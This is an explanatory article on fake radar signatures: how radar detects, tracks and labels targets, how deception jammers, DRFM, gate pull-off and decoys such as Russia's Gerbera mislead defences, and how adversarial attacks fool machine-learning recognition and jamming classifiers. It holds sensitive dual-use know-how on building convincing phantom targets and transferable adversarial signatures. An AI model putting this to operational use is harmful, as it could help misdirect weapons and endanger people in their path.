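# Fake radar signatures that lead AI-driven weapons to fire at phantom targets

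## How a radar contact becomes a target

Radar finds objects by sending out radio waves and measuring the small part that bounces back. It works at night and through cloud and smoke, often at ranges of hundreds of kilometres, so armed forces use it to watch the sky and the sea, aim guns and guide missiles. An operator or a computer infers what an object is from its radar signature, the pattern of strength, motion and shape in the returning energy.

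A fake radar signature is a pattern that someone has produced or altered to mislead the crew or computer interpreting it. It may create a phantom target, which the crew or computer treats as a real object worth attacking although nothing is there. Or it may give a real object a false identity, so that a truck passes for a missile launcher. Armed forces practised radar deception long before computers could label a radar return. Machine-learning models now do some of the labelling, and some weapons are capable of automated engagement, meaning they can select and attack a target without a separate human decision for that target.

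A false signature can enter at several points between the antenna and the weapon. These points are easiest to find by following one echo through the whole chain. In this example, a ship's radar transmits at 10 gigahertz, and an aircraft 15 kilometres away flies straight at the ship at 300 metres per second.

### From pulse to contact

The radar sends out a short pulse, which spreads as it travels. Part of it strikes the aircraft and scatters, and a tiny fraction of the scattered energy returns to the antenna. *Introduction to Radar Systems* (O'Donnell, 2002), a lecture from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives the example of a radar that transmits a megawatt and receives a microwatt, a trillionth of what it sent. Because the energy spreads on the way out and on the way back, the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns an echo one sixteenth as strong.

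Distance follows from the delay. If *c* is the speed of light and *t* the time between pulse and echo, the range is

R = c × t / 2

where the division by two accounts for the pulse going out and back. The echo from the aircraft arrives after 100 microseconds, and 300,000,000 × 0.0001 / 2 gives 15,000 metres.

The radar measures speed using the Doppler effect, which also changes the pitch of a passing siren. An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo by 2v / λ, where *v* is the speed of approach and *λ* the wavelength. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, so an aircraft approaching at 300 metres per second shifts the echo by 2 × 300 / 0.03, or 20,000 hertz. Only motion along the line to the radar shifts the echo, so an aircraft crossing at a right angle produces no shift, however fast it flies. The radar can also use the Doppler shift to filter out clutter, the echoes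 from the ground, sea and rain, which can be much stronger than the echo from an aircraft. This works because clutter moves slowly or not at all.

How strong the echo is depends on the object's radar cross-section. This is the area of an imaginary surface that would catch the arriving energy, scatter it evenly in all directions and so produce an echo of the same strength. Shape, material and viewing angle affect it as well as size. Showman (2011), in *Radar Fundamentals*, a tutorial for radio engineers, lists typical values:

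| Object | Radar cross-section (square metres) |
|---|---|
| Moth | 0.000001–0.0001 |
| Pigeon | 0.001–0.01 |
| Person | 0.3–1.2 |
| Light aircraft, from nose or tail | 0.6–3 |
| Small fighter, from nose or tail | 1.5–4 |
| Large airliner, from nose or tail | 40–100 |
| Tank | 20–200 |
| Aircraft carrier | 300,000–1,000,000 |

A light aircraft can return as strong a radar signal as a small fighter, and a tank as strong a signal as an airliner, so signal strength alone is poor evidence of what an object is. Engineers can also build a small object that reflects like a large one, which is how decoys work.

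The echo then has to stand out from the noise of the receiver's own electronics. The processor slides an exact copy of the transmitted pulse along the incoming signal and measures at each instant how well the two match. This process, called matched filtering, produces a peak where an echo lines up with the copy. A plain pulse one microsecond long cannot separate two objects less than 150 metres apart, so many radars transmit a long pulse with a changing frequency or a code inside it. The filter compresses the echo of this pulse into a narrow spike, which sharpens the measurement of distance. Because the filter responds to the waveform regardless of its origin, an opponent's faithful replay of the pulse passes through as easily as a true echo.

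Next the radar compares the filter's output with a threshold and registers any return above it as a contact, meaning a possible object. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms from peaks of noise but causes the radar to miss more real objects. In Showman's worked case, a steady echo about 21 times as strong as the noise gives a 90 per cent chance of detection at a false-alarm probability of one in a million. At that probability, a radar that tests a million combinations of distance and speed in each sweep will register about one false alarm per sweep. Noise and clutter vary from place to place, so many radars estimate them from neighbouring cells and adjust the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate roughly constant.

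This step does not identify the object. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025) point out in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* that a false echo only has to exceed the detection threshold, even if it is weaker than the echo from the aircraft it accompanies.

### From contact to track

A single contact is weak evidence, so a program called a tracker looks for contacts that could come from the same object. If the ship's antenna turns once every four seconds, the aircraft should be 1,200 metres closer on the next sweep. The tracker predicts a position 13.8 kilometres away, and if a new contact falls within a margin of error around that position, it links the two. After several such matches the system has a track, a series of contacts that it treats as one moving object. The tracker drops contacts that have no plausible successor, which removes most of the random false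 alarms.

Engineers write much of this stage as fixed rules. Ross Anderson's 2020 textbook chapter *Electronic and Information Warfare* describes two of the most common: a range gate, which restricts the radar to objects between certain distances, and a velocity gate, which restricts it to objects approaching or receding within certain speeds. Adaptive cruise control in cars uses similar gates to exclude oncoming traffic. These rules can fail when real objects behave in ways the designer did not expect. The MiG-29, a Soviet fighter, could slow down in level flight more sharply than some radar designers had anticipated, and its pilots used the manoeuvre to make hostile radars lose them. Deception can also exploit the rules by creating false signals that satisfy them.

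### From track to identity

A track gives an object's position and speed but doesn't identify it. Some clues to its identity come from how its parts affect the echo. The turning blades of a jet engine, for instance, modulate the echo in a distinctive way. A radar with fine enough range resolution can also separate the echoes from different parts of an object and produce a rough profile of it. For objects on the ground, an image provides the most information about identity.

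Ordinary radar makes poor images because sharpness depends on the size of the antenna. According to NASA's *What is SAR*, a satellite transmitting at a wavelength of about 5 centimetres would need an antenna some 4,250 metres long to pick out details of 10 metres. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) instead uses a small antenna on a moving aircraft or satellite, which sends pulses from many points along its path and records each echo. A computer calculates how the distance between the antenna and a given spot on the ground changes along the path, then uses this to align the echoes for that spot and add them up. Echoes from the spot reinforce one another, while those from elsewhere largely cancel. Repeating this for every spot produces an image as sharp as one from an antenna as long as the stretch of path used. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)?*,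 that stretch is often several hundred metres for an aircraft.

The resulting image looks like a black-and-white photograph but misleads anyone who reads it as one. Calm water and other smooth surfaces look black because they reflect the pulse away from the sensor. Each cell of the image combines echoes from many small reflectors, which add up or cancel by chance and cover the picture in a grain called speckle. The top of a tower can be closer to the radar than its base, so the echo from the top returns sooner and the tower appears to lean towards the sensor, an effect called layover. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists configuration, material, camouflage and viewing angle among the things that change a vehicle's appearance, so two images of the same type of vehicle may differ widely, and images of different types may look alike.

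Only someone with training and experience can tell such images apart, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), and there are a great many to examine. In June 2025, two companies, ICEYE and Capella Space, were operating 48 and 7 SAR satellites respectively. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SAIPAS* that automatic recognition becomes necessary when the volume is large and time is short.

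A machine-learning model, called the recognition model, then assigns the radar return a class, such as tank, drone or jamming. Developers train it on labelled examples until it can label new ones. Earlier systems relied on statistical methods or explicit models of the target. Over the past decade, neural networks have replaced them in research, and they perform significantly better. They are still sensitive to speckle and to the angle of view, and labelled data is scarce because SAR images are expensive to collect and armed forces keep many of them secret. Much of the public research therefore uses one collection, MSTAR, which contains images from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the US research agency DARPA, each with a military vehicle in the centre. Doing well on these images does not show that a model can handle a cluttered battlefield.

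General-purpose vision-language models do not remove the difficulty. *SARLANG-1M* (2025) notes that developers train them mostly on ordinary colour photographs rather than SAR images. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) counts a model built for SAR as mature only if it can reliably interpret speckle, shadow and layover, not just tell a radar image from a photograph.

Recognition models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, a weakness that thresholds and speed gates do not share in the same form. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Here the input is a radar return or image, and the model may assign the object to the wrong class or fail to register it at all.

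### Threat ranking, fixed rules and learned models

Once contacts have tracks and labels, the system or its crew decides which to deal with first. One factor is how soon each contact will arrive. An aircraft 15 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres per second will arrive in 50 seconds, so it outranks a slower one at the same distance. Heading and identity also matter. The recognition model's errors do the most damage through identity, because the wrong label can move a harmless contact to the top of the list.

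None of this requires machine learning. The matched filter, the adjustable threshold and the speed gate are older than modern neural networks, and a weapon can detect a target and fire on it using such rules alone. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun in service since 1980, can search for, track and fire on an incoming missile in this way. The Exocet missiles of the 1982 Falklands war carried a radar that worked out a target's direction from each single pulse by comparing the signals at four linked antennas. When the US Department of Defense revised its policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023, an official said that "not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI-enabled capabilities" (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). A phantom that fools fixed rules poses a different problem from one that fools a learned model, even if the weapon fires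 in both cases.

Machine learning has spread unevenly across the wider field. Some of the best-documented programmes are in electronic warfare, where the task is to recognise and counter an opponent's signals rather than to identify an object from its echo. DARPA began a project on learning to jam unfamiliar radio communications in 2010 and another on countering unfamiliar radars in 2012. In 2024 the US Air Force gave the Southwest Research Institute $6.4 million to develop algorithms that pick out previously unknown radar signals. In December 2025, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* reported that such learning systems had reached testing and evaluation, but that full operational use "has not happened yet".

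AI has gone further in the software that helps staff choose targets. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military has used its Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems. This software comes near the end of the chain, so any mistake made in an earlier step can be passed on to it.

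### Who decides to fire

The last step is the decision to attack, and people can take part in it in three ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets them out as US policy defines them:

- **Human in the loop** (semi-autonomous): the weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected.
- **Human on the loop** (human-supervised): the weapon selects and engages targets, but a person can monitor it and halt an attack.
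- **Human out of the loop** (fully autonomous): once activated, the weapon selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator".

These categories describe the person's role, not how sophisticated the machine is. A gun that follows fixed rules can be fully autonomous, and a missile with an onboard neural network can be semi-autonomous. A person's presence also doesn't guarantee an independent check, because people tend to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence should make them doubt it.

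Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, contrary to a common belief, not a human in the loop. The required judgment covers decisions about when, where and why to use a weapon as well as approval of each shot. The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided that the weapons did not select people as targets. A crew has the least time to question a radar contact during such attacks. The rules for learned models are stricter in one respect, since a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

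The US directive's definitions may change. A presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts. A month later, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complained that people routinely confuse the existing categories. Radar-guided missiles are an easy case to confuse. The directive counts certain "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target before launch. But if such a missile uses its own radar to find that target in flight, a false echo can still draw it to something other than the real ship or aircraft the person approved.

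## False echoes, decoys and false identities

A radar-directed weapon can fire at the wrong thing for four reasons, which accounts of "spoofed" radars often treat as one. The reasons differ in what is really at the position the weapon fires at and in where the mistake arises.

| Case | What is at the position | What the antenna receives | Where the mistake arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom target | Nothing | A signal from elsewhere, or a peak of noise | Detection and tracking |
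| Decoy | An object built to resemble something else | A real echo | The inference from echo to object |
| False identity | A real object, such as an airliner or a truck | A real echo, sometimes altered | The label |
| Corrupted data | Anything | An accurate echo | Training examples, target files or logs |

Corrupted data can make a system misidentify a target even when its sensor works properly. Someone may have labelled trucks as missile launchers in the images used to train a recognition model, or altered the files the system uses to identify contacts. A better radar would not help, and an engineer who replays the recorded echo will find nothing wrong with it, whereas a recording of a jammer's phantom contains the false signal.

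Decoys and false identities overlap, because a decoy that works is also misidentified. The practical difference is that a shot at a decoy destroys something built to be shot at, while a shot at an airliner that a crew has mistaken for a bomber destroys a plane full of passengers.

Some methods of deception are hard to classify. Chaff is a cloud of metal-coated fibres that reflects radar waves. It contains no aircraft or ship, but the fibres are real objects that return a real echo, so chaff is closer to a decoy than to a phantom. Some navies strengthen the echo of a small escort ship until it resembles that of a much larger warship. This is a false identity, because the escort is a real and valuable vessel. A single track can also change category partway through, if a jammer draws the radar from a real aircraft to a phantom.

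### How a jammer makes a false target

Deception jamming starts with the radar's own pulse. In the earlier example, a ship's radar detected an aircraft 15 kilometres away from an echo that arrived after 100 microseconds. Suppose the aircraft carries a jammer that captures each pulse and sends back an altered copy. If the ship transmits a pulse s(t), the two signals that return are

true echo: a × s(t − τ), shifted in frequency by f

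false echo: b × s(t − τ − Δτ), shifted in frequency by f + Δf

Here *a* and *b* are the signal strengths, *τ* is the round-trip delay and *f* is the Doppler shift from the aircraft's motion. The jammer controls *b*, the extra delay *Δτ* and the extra frequency shift *Δf*.

The radar calculates range from delay, so an extra delay of Δτ adds c × Δτ / 2 to the apparent range, where c is the speed of light. A copy that leaves 20 microseconds late adds 300,000,000 × 0.00002 / 2, or 3,000 metres, and the ship's radar registers a second object 18 kilometres away.

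The frequency shift sets the false speed. At the ship's wavelength of 3 centimetres, an extra 2,000 hertz adds 30 metres per second to the apparent speed of approach. The strength of the copy determines how large the object seems. These values have to change together for a false target to keep moving convincingly. If an object approaches at 300 metres per second, the delay shortens by 2 microseconds every second, and the frequency shift has to match that speed. Defenders can look for copies in which the changing delay and the frequency shift imply different speeds.

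A jammer doesn't need much power to produce a false echo. A real echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the radar's signal travels out and back, while the jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. A small transmitter can therefore match the echo of a large aircraft at long range, though this advantage shrinks as the aircraft gets closer to the radar.

A jammer's position limits where it can create false targets. A jammer that only delays each pulse can create them only farther from the radar than itself. To create one closer to the radar, it has to predict the next pulse and send a stored copy early, which is difficult if the radar varies its timing and frequency at random. The copies also come from the jammer's direction, so the false targets tend to line up behind it. The jammer can avoid this by sending a signal strong enough to enter through the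 antenna's sidelobes, the directions in which the antenna is only weakly sensitive. The radar then registers the false target in the direction its main beam is pointing.

### Digital radio frequency memory

A jammer needs a good copy of the radar's pulse to produce a convincing false echo. Early jammers stored the pulse by circulating it through an amplifier, and the signal deteriorated with every pass. Digital radio frequency memory (DRFM), which appeared in the technical literature in 1975, samples the incoming wave, stores the samples as numbers and turns them back into a radio signal when the jammer needs it. The stored copy does not deteriorate, and the jammer can delay it, shift its frequency or send it many times.

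Such a copy is coherent, meaning its peaks and troughs stay in step with those of the original. The matched filter therefore gives it the same advantage over noise as a true echo, which is a hundredfold if the radar compresses its pulse by that factor. Coherence also matters when the radar measures speed by comparing the wave across many pulses. A coherent copy produces a single clean value, as a solid object would, while a copy that drifts out of step smears across a range of speeds.

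Radar engineers also use DRFM in the laboratory to feed simulated targets to a new radar, which costs far less than flying real aircraft past it.

### Pulling a radar off its target

Jammers need different kinds of deception for a radar searching the sky and one already tracking an aircraft. Against a searching radar, the jammer usually creates many false targets. Each must exceed the detection threshold and pass the tracker's checks, and even then it is one unidentified track among many.

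Once a radar has locked on to an aircraft, it keeps a narrow range gate around the expected echo and moves the gate as the aircraft moves. In range gate pull-off, the jammer first sends a stronger copy of the echo with almost no extra delay, so that the copy overlaps the true echo and the gate settles on it. The jammer then gradually increases the delay, and the gate follows the copy away from the aircraft. By the time the extra delay reaches 20 microseconds, the gate is 3 kilometres behind the aircraft. If the jammer now stops transmitting, the gate is empty and the radar has to start searching again. Velocity gate pull-off works the same way, except that the jammer gradually changes the copy's frequency instead of its delay.

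The false signal in a pull-off takes over a track that the crew has already judged hostile. Unless someone reassesses the track, the phantom keeps its hostile label and its place in the queue, whereas a false target created during search would first have to be judged hostile and given a place. The usual purpose is to save the aircraft, and where the missile goes instead makes no difference to the pilot, though it may matter to anyone in its path.

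A ship under attack can draw a missile away by releasing a cloud of chaff so close to itself that the missile's radar cannot separate the two echoes. The wind carries the cloud one way while the ship turns another, and if the cloud returns the stronger echo, the missile tends to follow it.

### What decoys are for

A physical decoy avoids many of the jammer's difficulties. It reflects whatever pulse reaches it, so it does not have to capture or predict one, and its echo is naturally coherent. A flying decoy also has a real speed and direction, so the delay and Doppler shift of its echo agree. However, someone has to build and launch each decoy, and it is usually lost.

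Air forces have used flying decoys for decades. The US Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD) is a small jet-powered missile without a warhead. A combat aircraft releases it, and it flies a planned route while imitating the radar signature of a larger aircraft. One version also carries a jammer, which can surround the decoy's real echo with false ones.

Decoys serve three aims. One is to saturate a defence, which can engage only so many contacts in the time available. Suppose a defence can fire at 60 drones before they arrive, enough to engage every drone in an attack by 60 armed ones. If 40 decoys come with them and the crews cannot tell them apart, on average 24 of the 60 shots will go to decoys. That lets 24 armed drones get past without being fired at, even if the crews do their jobs correctly and their weapons work.

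Another aim is to draw fire away from something more valuable. Chaff can lead a missile away from a ship, and decoys sent ahead of the main attack can use up the defenders' ammunition. The third aim is to make defenders reveal their positions, which they do when they switch on a radar or fire a missile. The attacker can then strike them later or route the next attack around them.

### Russian decoys over Ukraine

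Russia's drone campaign against Ukraine combines false echoes, decoys and false identities on a large scale. Its main weapon is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and usually carries about 50 kilograms of explosives. Russia now builds its own version, the Geran. Two cheaper drones, the Gerbera (made largely of foam and plywood) and the Parodiya, often fly with it. Both carry a reflector that makes them look like a Shahed on radar.

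The late 2024 Associated Press investigation *Operation False Target* traces Russia's decoy drone plan to late 2022. A person familiar with Russian drone production told the agency that the plan was meant to leave Ukrainian crews in complete uncertainty about what was deadly and what was "essentially a foam toy". "For us, it's just a point on the radar," said Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force. Radar showed a drone's speed, direction and altitude, but crews could not identify it in flight, so they had to jam it or shoot it down. One soldier who brought down about a dozen drones found one stuffed with rags and foam.

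Ihnat has also given the best official figures for the share of decoys. In February 2025 he described an even split between Shaheds and decoys (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported his count for one night that July, when about 300 of 728 drones, or roughly 41 per cent, were Shaheds. By October he put the usual share of decoys at 40 per cent (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*).

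Outside analysts' counts are close to this. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, found that 3,065 of the 5,131 drones launched that month were strike drones, which leaves 40 per cent as decoys. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung arrived at 38 per cent for the same month and total. For May 2026, Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) gives 30 to 40 per cent. If crews cannot identify a drone in flight, these splits must rest partly on wreckage, flight behaviour or estimates, so a difference of a few points means little.

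The official totals are also easy to misread because they can include decoys. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, cites the Air Force's count of 2,200 "attack drones" from the night before 1 April through 8 April, including 1,430 of the Shahed type. The remaining 35 per cent probably included many decoys, but the count does not list them separately. Likewise, the 433 "strike drones" reported in NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026) for the night before 1 November included Gerberas and Parodiyas.

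The decoy shares from 2025 may be too high for late 2026. Russia has been launching many more jet-powered drones, which on some days in November 2026 made up as much as 95 per cent of the total, according to Ihnat in Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026). A slow foam drone imitates a jet poorly, because speed is one of the few things the radar measures.

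### The cost of shooting at everything

Whether decoys are worth their price depends on what the defender fires at them. Most published prices come from journalists; Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, for example, covers the Russian drones. The price of Ukrainian interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones, comes from an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). The figure for Western missiles comes from *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) by Édouard Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. He has since founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in showing that they are worth their price.

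| Item | Reported unit cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gerbera | $2,000–3,000 | Frontliner |
| Russian decoys in general | Under $10,000 | Maurin |
| Shahed | $50,000–70,000 | Frontliner |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | Up to $3,000 on average | Euromaidan Press |
| Western surface-to-air missile | Several hundred thousand to several million dollars | Maurin |

Suppose Russia attacks with 60 Shaheds and 40 Gerberas, and Ukraine uses exactly one interceptor on each. At $2,500 each, the Gerberas cost Russia $100,000. If every interceptor is a $500,000 missile, Ukraine spends $20 million on the decoys alone, or 200 times what they cost. If every interceptor is a $3,000 drone, it spends $120,000 on them, which is close to an even exchange. Against the Shaheds, the same drone gives Ukraine a clear advantage, because it costs $3,000 and each Shahed is worth at least $50,000. The Gerbera is therefore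 useful to Russia even against a defence that can shoot down armed drones for much less than they cost.

Ukraine has even cheaper options, including heavy machine guns and false satellite-navigation signals that steer drones off course, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*. The paper calculates what Russia paid for each target it struck, because CSIS did not have data specific enough to work out a cost exchange. The 200-to-1 ratio is best read as the cost ratio when a defender has only missiles to fire. Price is also only part of the comparison, because missiles take time to replace and an armed drone that gets through can do damage worth far more than an interceptor.

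Some decoys also gather information. The Associated Press described one with a live camera that locates Ukrainian air defences and sends back their positions before it crashes. Perepechko reports in *Russian fake drones “Gerbers” have foreign parts* that Ukrainian military intelligence has found the Gerbera can carry out electronic reconnaissance, detect air-defence positions and record the hits of other drones. A crew that fires at such a drone wastes ammunition and may also reveal its own position.

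The Gerbera can also carry a warhead. Ukrainian military researchers now call it "multipurpose" and reserve the word "imitator" for the Parodiya, according to Ukrinform's *«Шахед», «Гербера» і «Пародія»* (June 2026). United24 Media lists electronic intelligence, one-way attack and use as a decoy among the Gerbera's roles, and reported that a Gerbera shot down in February 2026 had a mount for a smaller attack drone.

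The Gerbera is therefore the hardest case to place in the four categories. An empty one is a decoy, but an armed one that a crew takes for a Shahed is a real weapon with a false identity, and it is worth shooting down even though the crew misidentified it. The two can look the same on radar, and the difference may only become clear from the wreckage. Neither is a phantom, because both are real, hostile aircraft.

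### What was possible before machine learning

False radar signatures were already misleading automatic systems in the 1940s. During the Second World War, British engineers tested a fighter radar, the AI Mk. IX, that could follow a target without an operator steering it. (AI stood for "airborne interception".) They expected it to ignore strips of foil dropped by another aircraft, because the foil would slow down abruptly and fall out of the range gate. Instead, the radar locked on to the foil and the aircraft disappeared from the display.

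Before neural networks came to dominate research on radar recognition, jammers could already create false objects at chosen distances and speeds and take over existing tracks. They could also imitate some of the fine structure that high-resolution radar measures, making one type of craft resemble another. These techniques didn't require a learned model on either side. They worked because the radar followed rules that an engineer could study and satisfy, such as a threshold, a gate or an expected speed.

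A recognition model has no such list of rules. An engineer using the older methods to give a phantom or decoy a convincing identity has to guess which details of the signature matter and copy them. Machine learning can search for these details automatically.

The Ukrainian case shows how much decoys can achieve without that help, but it is weak evidence about AI-driven weapons. The crews in the Associated Press report had little more than position and speed data, and people decided when to shoot. Maurin thinks armies should try to deceive automated classifiers as well as commanders, but he calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake, so a new decoy might only work well until the defender has collected enough examples of it. Even correctly identifying a Gerbera would be of limited use,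 because the crew still wouldn't know whether it carried a warhead.

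## How machine learning can shape a false radar signature

A jammer with a good copy of a radar's pulse can place a false object at a chosen distance and speed. If the weapon behind the radar also uses a recognition model, a phantom target has to meet three conditions:

1. Its signal exceeds the detection threshold, and its contacts move plausibly enough for the tracker to join them.
2. It survives any check for jamming.
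3. The recognition model gives it the label the deceiver wants, such as "bomber". A phantom labelled "bird" is unlikely to draw fire.

Digital jammers could meet the detection condition before machine learning was used, but the jamming check is harder to pass when the defender has trained a network to perform it. In *MFE-STN*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a module that helps networks tell real objects in SAR images from false ones that a jammer has inserted. On simulated data, it raised the average F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong identifications, by 12.19 per cent. *A Scattering Feature-Enhanced Network for SAR Deceptive Jamming Discrimination* reports an average accuracy of 94.97 per cent at the same task on its own dataset. If networks did this well in the field, most false SAR targets would fail the check unless the deceiver had shaped them to pass it.

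The chances of meeting each condition also multiply if they are independent. A phantom with a 90 per cent chance of getting past the threshold and tracker, and a 70 per cent chance at each of the other two steps, would succeed 44 per cent of the time. None of the studies below tests all three conditions together.

| Line of research | Condition it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on networks that recognise jamming | Jamming check | Whether a false echo can pass as a real object |
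| Reflectors or jamming that change a vehicle's label | Label | Whether the method works with no vehicle there |
| Attacks on ship detectors | Detection, within an image | Whether the attacker can choose where false ships appear |
| Generated images of vehicles | Label | Whether a recognition model accepts them |
| Jammers that learn from the radar's reactions | Mainly detection and tracking | Whether they can obtain a chosen label |

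Much of the SAR research starts with a real vehicle or ship and tries to hide it or change its label. The object already produces an echo that the radar can detect, so the attacker only has to disturb the label, and any wrong label will do if the aim is to protect a tank. Someone creating a phantom has to supply the whole echo and get the model to assign one particular label. The same search methods apply to phantoms, as does the finding that small changes can alter a model's answer, but the success rates don't. Creating a phantom is easier in one respect, because the deceiver controls the entire signal and doesn't have to work around a real echo.

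*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensing with radio waves, treats forging a signal for a nonexistent target and altering a signal to fool a learned model as separate attacks. A false radar signature shaped by machine learning would combine the two.

### Small changes optimised against a model

A recognition model gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. During training, developers adjust the model's internal weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the score for the correct class falls. An attacker reverses this process, leaving the weights alone and adjusting the radar return so that the loss rises. The result is an adversarial signature. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, state the objective in its simplest form:

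maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original return, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, *L* the loss and *δ* the change. The attacker may alter any single value in the return by at most *ε*.

In research on photographs, the limit on the size of the change keeps people from noticing it. This matters less for SAR images because, as Lemeire and colleagues point out, they are hard for people to interpret. Radar attackers still need a limit, because a transmitter or reflector can produce only certain changes and too much added energy can set off a jamming alarm.

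Small changes to the input can have a large effect because a model combines many values. A toy model might multiply each of 1,000 values by either +1 or −1 and add up the results. If an attacker can change each value by only 0.01, random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.3. An attacker who knows the signs can match every change to them and move the total by 10. A neural network is far more complicated, but an attacker with access to it can still calculate which way to change each value to raise the loss, a measure of the model's error, then make a small change in that direction and repeat.

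An attack using the formula succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. To get a particular label, the attacker instead reduces the loss for that label. Creating a phantom requires this targeted version, which is harder because only one wrong answer counts. The success rates below for recognition models count any wrong answer as a success.

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on eight networks trained to identify the military vehicles in the MSTAR collection. They had full access to each network and warped each image slightly. The networks misidentified the warped images 78.62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 74.11 per cent for the best of eight earlier methods. The team allowed more warping in the background than on the vehicle, because the networks relied heavily on the ground around it. A phantom with an accurate tank signature might therefore not be labelled "tank"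 in unfamiliar surroundings. The team altered finished images and considers the same warping hard to produce through a real radar.

### Substitute models and transfer

In a white-box attack like this one, the attacker has access to the model's internal workings. An opponent would rarely have such access to the software in someone else's weapon. In a black-box attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, optimises the signature against it and then tries the signature on the real model. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to rely on some of the same features.

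A false signature transfers poorly to other models if the attacker fits it too closely to the substitute model's quirks. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, measured this trade-off in networks that recognise jamming. An established attack fooled the model it was prepared on 93.11 per cent of the time, but other models only 43.89 per cent of the time. The team's own attack fooled the substitute less often (85.00 per cent) but the other models much more often (67.46 per cent).

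Lemeire and colleagues warn that an attack developed on a substitute model may transfer less well to the real model if the two were trained on different kinds of data. An attack is therefore easier in an experiment that trains both models on the same dataset than against an unfamiliar weapon.

The signal's path to the radar causes a similar problem. The signal may arrive slightly early or late, with its phase rotated or with extra noise, so a change calculated for one exact recording no longer fits. Attackers therefore distort the signal at random many times during preparation and maximise the model's average loss over all the copies. The resulting signature works on more of the copies, though it is not perfect for any one of them.

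Xing and colleagues prepared their attack in this way and tested it on 256 signals. The attack stayed fully effective at every time shift and phase rotation they tried, while earlier methods fell to about 72 per cent at some of them. But the team had chosen signals on which the deception already worked, so the test measures how well a successful attack survives distortion, not how often attacks succeed. Averaging also protects only against the distortions the attacker includes, and the study left out echoes that reach the radar by several routes and the Doppler effects of fast manoeuvres.

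### An attack on the jamming check

The networks in this study identify which kind of jamming a radar is receiving. Data from real engagements is secret, so the researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology simulated 1,000 signals for each of ten kinds of jamming. Six of these kinds were single techniques and four were combinations.

The researchers attacked nine networks from three families. Convolutional networks detect local patterns, recurrent networks process a signal in order and carry information forward, and transformers directly compare distant parts of it. All nine recognised more than 98 per cent of the unaltered test signals. Each network served as the substitute for attacks on the other eight, which gave 72 pairs.

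Across these pairs, the attack succeeded 67.01 per cent of the time on average. The best earlier method managed 56.65 per cent, so the 10.36 per cent improvement that Xing and colleagues announce is in percentage points. Success depended strongly on the families involved:

| Substitute | Model attacked | Best earlier method overall (%) | Xing and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 63.34 | 76.85 |
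| Transformer | Recurrent | 60.37 | 71.17 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 51.38 | 66.50 |
| Recurrent | Convolutional | 58.55 | 60.07 |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 33.55 | 52.73 |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 36.95 | 42.55 |

Transformers were the hardest models to fool with attacks developed on other model families. An attacker who does not know which family the defender uses could therefore do much better or worse than average.

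For phantom targets, the main limitation is that the networks could only classify signals as one of ten kinds of jamming. Fooling a network therefore only changes which kind it reports. The radar might then use an ineffective countermeasure, but it would still detect the jamming. To test whether a false echo can pass as genuine, the researchers would have to add a class for echoes from real objects.

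A change that fools a network is no use if it spoils the false echo, so the team also simulated its effect on one kind of jamming, which creates several false targets at once. After matched filtering, the highest false peak was as strong as before, but the noise around the peaks had risen by 5.8 decibels, or nearly fourfold. The researchers consider this acceptable for a radar that adjusts its detection threshold to the noise, though a phantom that barely exceeded the old threshold could disappear.

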